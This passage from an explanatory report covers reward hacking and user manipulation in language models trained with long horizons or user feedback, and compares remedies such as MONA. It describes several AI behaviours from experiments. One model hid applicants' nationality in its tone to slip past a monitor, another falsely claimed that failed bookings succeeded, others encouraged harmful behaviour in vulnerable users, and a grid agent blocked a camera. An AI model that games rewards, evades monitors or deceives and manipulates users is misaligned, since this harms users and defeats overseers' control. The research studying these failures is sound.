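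With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the second step responded to the difference. Neither step looked wrong by itself. Training over a longer horizon had therefore taught the model to prepare for something its developers had tried to prevent.

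### Influencing the user

When the final verdict comes from a user, a model can also raise its reward by changing the user. Suppose an honest reply gets a rating of 0.8 and the user rates each of the next ten conversations at 0.7. A reply that discourages the user from asking anyone else for advice gets only 0.6, but the user comes to depend on the chatbot and rates each of the next ten conversations at 0.9. The honest reply gets the higher rating, but the other reply leads to a higher total over all eleven conversations, 9.6 compared with 7.8.

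Even without such long horizons, training on user feedback can produce manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded. When another model filtered problematic conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip.

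In simulated therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who rewarded it for doing so. This happened even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. The model behaved properly with nearly everyone else, and it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety data did little to reduce the behavior, even when that data made up 75 percent of the training mixture.

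Another task came closer to rewarding long-run influence. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

These experiments don't show that longer horizons make manipulation worse. The main conversations lasted only one or two turns, and extending the training horizon to as many as ten steps didn't significantly increase harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective. The experiments do show that a developer who adopts longer feedback needs a measure that the model can't improve just by changing the user's opinion. For example, whether a television supports 3D is a safer measure than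 whether its buyer returns to the chatbot.

### Short training, long foresight

MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' proposed solution, moves the foresight from the training algorithm to the overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes different quantities:

$$\text{Ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

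In the MONA formula, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The formula excludes later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that would raise them.

One of the experiments used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. But it could push a box in front of the camera and deliver both.

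Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25. Without discounting, the intended route earns 0.90 and the trick earns 1.75, so ordinary training favors the trick. A MONA overseer expects the agent to deliver one box. A step towards the hole leaves 9 steps and a future reward of 0.91, while a step towards the camera leaves 11 steps and a future reward of 0.89. Both steps carry the same 0.01 penalty, so the agent heads for the hole. In the experiment, MONA's agent delivered one box, while agents with a long enough training horizon blocked the camera.

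MONA also kept the loan model to about the best score possible without using nationality. But the protection failed when Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and based approval of the rewritten application on the result. The model again learned to hide nationality in the application's tone, because doing so improved the copy's decisions.

This result puts MONA in conflict with most of the other remedies. Simulated conversations and delayed ratings replace the rater's prediction with what followed, which MONA's approval must not use. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant had lied within a conversation, and feedback after the outcome corrected it. Outcome feedback can therefore correct a single reply that misleads the overseer, which MONA can't do, but it can also reward a sequence of steps that nobody understands. The better choice depends on which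 of these failures is more likely and more harmful.

MONA accounts for long-term consequences only as well as its overseer does. In the grid experiment, when the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a longer training horizon to complete the task, and longer horizons made the trick more likely. An overseer who sees questions as delays would train a MONA agent to guess rather than ask, just as short-sighted raters would in ordinary RLHF.

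Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking in the systems of 2025, so they didn't recommend MONA for those systems. They suggested it for cases where developers can trust neither the final measure nor their monitoring. An intermediate version gives the agent credit for rewards over a few steps and uses approval for everything later, though its effects are harder to predict.

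### Remedies compared

The table covers remedies that change the feedback or the training. Restarting agents that stop early needs neither.

| Remedy | Rated span | Rater's foresight | Training horizon | Evidence so far | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging questions after the user replies | Question, reply and answer | Little needed | One reply | More accurate answers with simulated users | Labels go out of date |
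| Simulating later turns (CollabLLM) | Reply and a few later turns | Mostly supplied by simulation | One reply | Higher satisfaction and faster writing in a study of 201 people | Unnecessary questions |
| Rating after the outcome (RLHS) | Conversation and simulated outcome | Supplied by simulation | Rated conversation | Better purchases by 200 people with imaginary money | Errors in the simulator |
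| Comparing whole conversations | Whole conversation | Needed only beyond the end | Whole conversation | About 60% wins over single-turn training, with small models and AI judges | Influencing users |
| Comparing two continuations (REFUEL) | Whole conversation | Needed only beyond the end | From the chosen turn to the end | Win rate 2.4 points above last-turn training | Noisy estimates, unrealistic users |
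| Reward models for several turns (MUSIC) | Several turns | Not tested | None, used only to select replies | Better conversations according to an AI judge | Rewarding turns that look good separately |
| Segments with end-state value (SP3O) | Segment | Essential, especially for short segments | Segment plus estimated future | Gains in robot simulations and toxicity training | Wrong estimates of the future |
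| Final result plus partial credit | Whole task and intermediate checks | Built into the checks | Usually the whole task | More successes in simulated household and shopping tasks | Visible progress outweighs the result |
| Approval of each step (MONA) | One step | Essential | One step | Prevented multi-step reward hacking in three simulated tasks | Useful steps that the overseer undervalues |
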